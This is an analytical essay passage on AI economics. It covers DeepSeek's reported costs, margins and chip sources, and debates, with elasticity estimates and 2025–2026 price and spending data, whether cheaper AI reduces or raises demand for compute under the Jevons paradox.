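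DeepSeek's figure of 147,000 GPU hours also weakens the suspicion that it kept quiet to hide chips. A fleet of 50,000 GPUs could supply that much computing time in about three hours, and 2,048 GPUs could do so in about three days, so publishing the figure would not have shown whether DeepSeek had hidden chips.

### From low prices to low costs

Emanuel's other evidence of efficiency was DeepSeek's prices. R1 cost about $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, a ratio of about 27. How much of this comes from efficiency depends on each company's markup, meaning its price divided by its cost:

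ratio of costs = ratio of prices × (DeepSeek's markup / OpenAI's markup)

If OpenAI and DeepSeek had the same markup, o1 would cost 27 times as much to run as R1. But Epoch believed that DeepSeek was selling R1 for little more than it cost to run, and that OpenAI's large margins explained most of the price gap. Patel and colleagues also thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

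Data that DeepSeek released a few weeks later suggest otherwise. Over 24 hours, its service for V3 and R1 processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to The Decoder. It used an average of about 227 servers with eight H800s each, which comes to $87,072 a day at $2 per GPU hour. Even if the whole cost is assigned to the output tokens, it is only $0.52 per million, less than a quarter of R1's price.

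DeepSeek calculated that if it had charged R1's prices for every token, it would have taken in $562,027. The "545%" profit margin in Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* comes from this calculation and is profit relative to cost; as a share of revenue, the margin is about 85%. Actual revenue was much lower because, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), V3 was cheaper than R1, the app and website were free, and DeepSeek offered discounts at night. The calculation also leaves out research and salaries. R1's prices covered the cost of the hardware that ran it, though DeepSeek may well have been losing money as a company.

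At list prices, DeepSeek's revenue would have been about 6.5 times its hardware cost, which helps Emanuel's case more than Epoch's. If OpenAI had the same markup on o1, then o1 would have cost 27 times as much to run as R1, matching the gap in price. Even if OpenAI charged 20 times its cost, o1 would have been about nine times as expensive to run as R1. OpenAI has not published o1's running costs, so outsiders can't determine the true ratio.

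But a high cost for o1 would not mean that the rest of the industry was wasteful. A month before R1, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported. Patel and colleagues described it as considerably cheaper than R1 and doubted that Google was selling it at cost. Emanuel compared DeepSeek's prices only with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the most expensive sellers.

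### DeepSeek's finances in 2026

Later figures make DeepSeek's theoretical margin more believable. In August 2026 The Information obtained DeepSeek's results for the first seven months of the year from people familiar with the company. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, its gross margin was 82.9% on its API but 44.6% overall. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO* summarized an earlier report that put the margin on its V4 flagship model at 70% to 80%. DeepSeek earned these margins while charging far less than American labs. Before a price increase in August, V4-Pro cost $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

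The company still lost about 715 million yuan ($106 million) in those seven months. It spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure, including server rental and chip purchases, compared with about 1.2 billion yuan ($180 million) in all of 2025, as 张 reported in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. DeepSeek had long resisted outside investors, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*, attributed its change of mind to surging computing costs.

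The 2025 total is about 32 times the reported cost of training V3, so Baker was right that a lab like DeepSeek spends far more than the cost of one training run. The total gives less support to SemiAnalysis, because at the firm's own average of $32,000 per GPU, $180 million would buy fewer than 6,000 chips. If DeepSeek received tens of thousands of H20s in 2025, they must have been much cheaper than that, or High-Flyer must have paid for many of them.

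### Restricted chips and copied answers

DeepSeek could own some Hopper chips without breaking US rules. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and H20s were still legal when R1 came out. H100s were never legal to sell there, so Amodei reasoned that if DeepSeek had any, someone must have smuggled them. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls. SemiAnalysis's count of 10,000 H100s implies otherwise, but the firm published no proof.

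Evidence of smuggling in general has become much stronger. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They note that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Ordinary servers and goods that pass through other countries explain part of the gap, but the average prices suggest that many of the machines contain AI chips. These figures are national and mostly cover later years, so they can't establish which chips DeepSeek had when it trained V3. Even if DeepSeek used smuggled H100s, Epoch's calculation would be the same, because an H100 does arithmetic no faster than an H800.

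The accusation that DeepSeek copied its rivals is more relevant to Emanuel's argument. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, and so gain some of the other model's ability for much less than it cost to create. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, and Baker doubted that R1 would have been possible without those models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training, but that accusation came more than a year after R1's release.

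DeepSeek replied to the charge about OpenAI in the Nature version of its paper. It said that V3's main training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added answers from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many such answers, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. Copying alone doesn't easily explain R1-Zero's progress, since that model improved by attempting problems and having its answers checked by simple rules. But R1-Zero started from V3, whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

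If V3 did learn a good deal from OpenAI's models, the $5.576 million figure leaves out part of the cost of developing its abilities. Other labs could still use DeepSeek's methods to catch up cheaply with an existing model. A lab trying to build the world's best model has no better one to copy, so it could not expect the same saving.

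## Whether cheaper AI means less or more demand for compute

Emanuel's division of compute demand is valid only if people do not use more AI as it gets cheaper. His best-known critics expected AI use to grow so much that the industry would need more chips.

### Coal, cloud computing and the Jevons paradox

The idea dates from 1865, when the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient engines would increase Britain's coal use. The country's leaders feared that it would run out of coal, and more efficient engines seemed to offer a way to make it last. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) recounts Jevons's reasoning. An engine that burns less coal for the same work is cheaper to run, so people buy more engines and find new uses for them, such as pumping water out of mines. Better blast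 furnaces likewise made the iron industry more profitable, and Jevons expected it to build so many new furnaces that total coal use would rise, even though each one used less.

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella wrote of DeepSeek in a post, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient (quoted in Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*).

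Two days later, an analyst asked Nadella about DeepSeek on an earnings call (Microsoft, 2025). Nadella credited DeepSeek with "some real innovations", but said that better software had already been making each generation of models about ten times cheaper to run. He argued that when token prices fall, people use more tokens and developers write more apps. He compared this with the arrival of cloud computing, when companies that began renting servers ended up using more of them.

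Nadella's post was about the use of AI, which can grow even while the use of compute falls. If people do ten times as much with models that are 30 times as efficient, they need only a third as much compute. A software company can do well in that case, but Nvidia can't.

Analysts at Bank of America made both points in the same week. McKenna (2025) reports in *Why DeepSeek is great news for Microsoft and software stocks* that Brad Sills and two colleagues also cited the Jevons paradox and expected smarter, cheaper models to speed up adoption by businesses. But Sills and another colleague warned that Oracle, which rents out Nvidia's GPUs, could lose business if its customers found they needed much less computing power. Richeng Piao, an economist interviewed by Northeastern University (2025), went further than Nadella's post by predicting higher GPU sales.

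The earnings call also included direct evidence against Emanuel's claim that the industry had far too much compute. Microsoft's revenue from AI cloud services had grown 157% in a year, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that customers still wanted more than it could supply. The company was short of power and data center space. Nadella did share a milder form of Emanuel's worry, saying that a company shouldn't buy too much hardware at once because better chips and software would soon provide more computing for the same money.

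### When efficiency raises total use

The Jevons paradox doesn't always hold. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect, and most who study modern energy markets find that it is fairly small, Planet Money reports. Someone who buys a more efficient car may take more road trips but still burns less fuel overall. As farmers became more productive, food became cheaper, but people didn't eat much more of it, so farming's share of American workers fell from 40% in 1900 to under 2% today. Jets also let each pilot carry passengers farther and faster, but people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots.

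Economists measure this difference by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI becomes *k* times as efficient, its price falls to 1/*k* of what it was, and the elasticity is *e* throughout. People then buy *k*^*e* times as much AI work, and each piece of work takes 1/*k* as much compute:

change in compute use = *k*^*e* × 1/*k* = *k*^(*e* − 1)

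For the higher of the two factors Emanuel suggested dividing by, 30, the results are:

| Elasticity | AI work | Compute use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1/30 of before |
| 0.5 | 5.5 times | 0.18 times |
| 1 | 30 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 164 times | 5.5 times |

The first row shows Emanuel's division taken literally. In the second row, people use more than five times as much AI, an increase Nadella could fairly call skyrocketing, but compute use falls by 82%. Compute use rises only if the elasticity is above one. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) called it "at best, questionable" that demand for AI would respond that strongly.

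The formula assumes that prices fall in proportion to the compute each task needs. If sellers keep part of the saving as profit, customers have less reason to use more, and compute use is lower than the formula gives. If competition also forces sellers to cut their margins, prices fall further than costs, and compute use can rise even when the elasticity is below one.

It also leaves out growth that has nothing to do with price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, growth would offset a single 30-fold saving in about 2.5 years at Anthropic and 3.1 years at OpenAI, even with no rebound. But labs keep finding new savings. If models become four times as efficient every year, as Amodei guessed, the amount of AI work has to more than quadruple every year for compute use to grow.

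### An estimate of the elasticity

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to measure how strongly customers respond to price. They collected data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one channel. OpenRouter handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025.

The economists studied open models, which anyone can download, because several companies often run the same one at different prices. Comparing price and use across different models would be misleading, since better models cost more and also attract more customers. If a company cuts its price for a model and gains customers that day, the model's quality can't be the reason. The data covered 32,539 combinations of company, model and day, and the analysis also allowed for differences in speed and in the length of text each company accepted.

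With no adjustment for model quality, the estimated elasticity was 0.55. Comparing companies that ran the same model raised it to 1.08, and also adjusting for lasting differences between the companies gave 1.11. At face value, 1.11 means that a 30-fold gain in efficiency would raise compute use by about 45%. But the standard error is 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.5.

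Demirer and colleagues concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run, though their estimates of elasticity were slightly above one. A company that cuts its price gains many of its new customers from others running the same model. Those customers count toward the company's elasticity but don't add to the total amount of AI in use. If every company cut its price together, nobody would gain from switching, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper companies automatically, so part of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers' decisions. Two of the four economists worked at Microsoft, and the result goes against its chief executive's prediction.

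They limited this conclusion to the short run. A business may take months to decide whether to build AI into its work, and it won't change its plans because of a one-day price drop. Large price declines from year to year could still lead to far more use, and the economists thought the rapid growth in tokens on OpenRouter was consistent with that. Day-to-day price changes are useful for studying competition between sellers, but they are little help in testing Jevons's argument, which was about new factories and railways.

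Other evidence in the study is mixed. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, so many customers care about more than price. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on other models. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast rather than especially capable, became popular without immediately reducing the use of rival models. That looks more like new use, although some of those customers may have switched from services outside OpenRouter.

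Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2026) that the price of a given level of ability has fallen about a thousandfold. Customers still paid roughly the same average price per token. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes the economists' explanation that firms were moving to more capable models as prices fell.

A better model often needs more compute, so a firm that upgrades can use as much compute as before without reading or writing any more tokens. The elasticity from OpenRouter can't capture this because it compares sellers of the same model.

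### The GPT-5.6 price cuts

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 were a larger test. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI halved the price of two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, for OpenRouter's customers. On 30 July it also cut their list prices, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna (Willison, 2026). Together, the cuts made Terra 60% cheaper and Luna 90%.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of two discounted GPT-5.6 models rose, 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, a third GPT-5.6 model that stayed at full price, rose only 11%. If price explained the whole increase for Terra and Luna, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

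But price doesn't explain all of the rise. OpenAI had released the models on 9 July, so OpenRouter was comparing the discount period with their first two and a half weeks, when use of a new model is usually still growing. When the discount ended, the price of both models doubled, but their combined use rose another 38% over the next six days. OpenRouter attributed this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. If a few customers can raise use that much after a price increase, they may also account for much of the rise during the discount.

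It is also unclear how much of the extra use was new. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and OpenRouter calculated that about three quarters of this gain came from other companies' models. But that calculation is based on market shares, and rivals' shares would have fallen even if every additional token had been new. Use of OpenAI's models nearly doubled while their share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that total use of OpenRouter rose by no more than about 15%, and use of rivals' models by up to 8%. Use of Anthropic's models, however, did not rise, so some of its customers may have switched. The rest of the extra use could have been new, or it could have replaced growth that rivals would otherwise have had.

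The price cuts were also far larger than OpenAI's reported efficiency gains. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts*, OpenAI attributed the cuts to engineering work that had reduced the cost of running its models by 20%. If that was the whole saving, 13.8 times as much use of Luna took about 11 times as much compute. But most of that increase would have come from OpenAI accepting a lower margin, which is ordinary price competition, not the Jevons paradox. OpenAI said in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* that meeting demand required "both more compute and more productive compute".

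### Prices and spending since 2025

AI has become much cheaper since Emanuel wrote, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall 30-fold in about 16 months.

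Spending on compute rose anyway. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Microsoft's capital expenditure rose by about two thirds, from $22.6 billion in the last three months of 2024 to $37.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Microsoft reported that its cloud revenue grew 26% over the same period, to more than $50 billion a quarter.

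Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, was $215.9 billion, up 65% from the year before. Its gross margin fell from 75% to about 71%, partly because new US export rules left it with H20 chips it could not sell to China. As a cautious example, Emanuel had asked what would happen to the shares if sales grew by 85% and the margin fell to 70%. Actual growth was slower, and the margin was almost the same.

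Nvidia's shares still did well, because investors had expected less than Emanuel's example suggests. He said the company was priced at about 20 times its expected 2025 sales. It was worth about $3.5 trillion just before the January fall, which implies expected sales of about $175 billion. Actual sales were nearly a quarter higher. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

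AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about how companies were financing AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Reuters did not list more efficient models as a cause, although falling prices make it harder to earn a good return.

### Why higher spending does not settle the question

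Rising spending shows that demand grew faster than efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth. Reasoning models write far more tokens per answer than earlier models, and agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can use many more. Both gave people reasons to buy more compute at any given price.

Suppose the cost of AI work falls 13-fold in a year while spending on it quadruples. People are buying 52 times as much work. If the lower price caused all of that increase, the elasticity is about 1.5, and Jevons is right. But if new abilities such as coding agents would have raised use tenfold even at the old price, the lower price accounts for only a 5.2-fold increase, and the elasticity is about 0.64. In that case, efficiency alone cut the need for compute by 60%, and spending quadrupled only because the models had become much more useful.

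Prices for the best models partly support the second explanation, because customers who pay more for a better model are not responding to cheaper AI. The investor Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus 5.

But the two causes are hard to separate, because earlier savings made many of the new uses affordable. An agent that works through millions of tokens to fix a program would have been prohibitively expensive at 2023 prices. Amodei argued in his essay on DeepSeek that companies also put their savings in training toward smarter models, because those are so valuable, and end up spending more. If so, some of the new abilities that seem to have raised demand independently of price are a result of cheaper compute, and an elasticity based on token prices alone would miss that effect.
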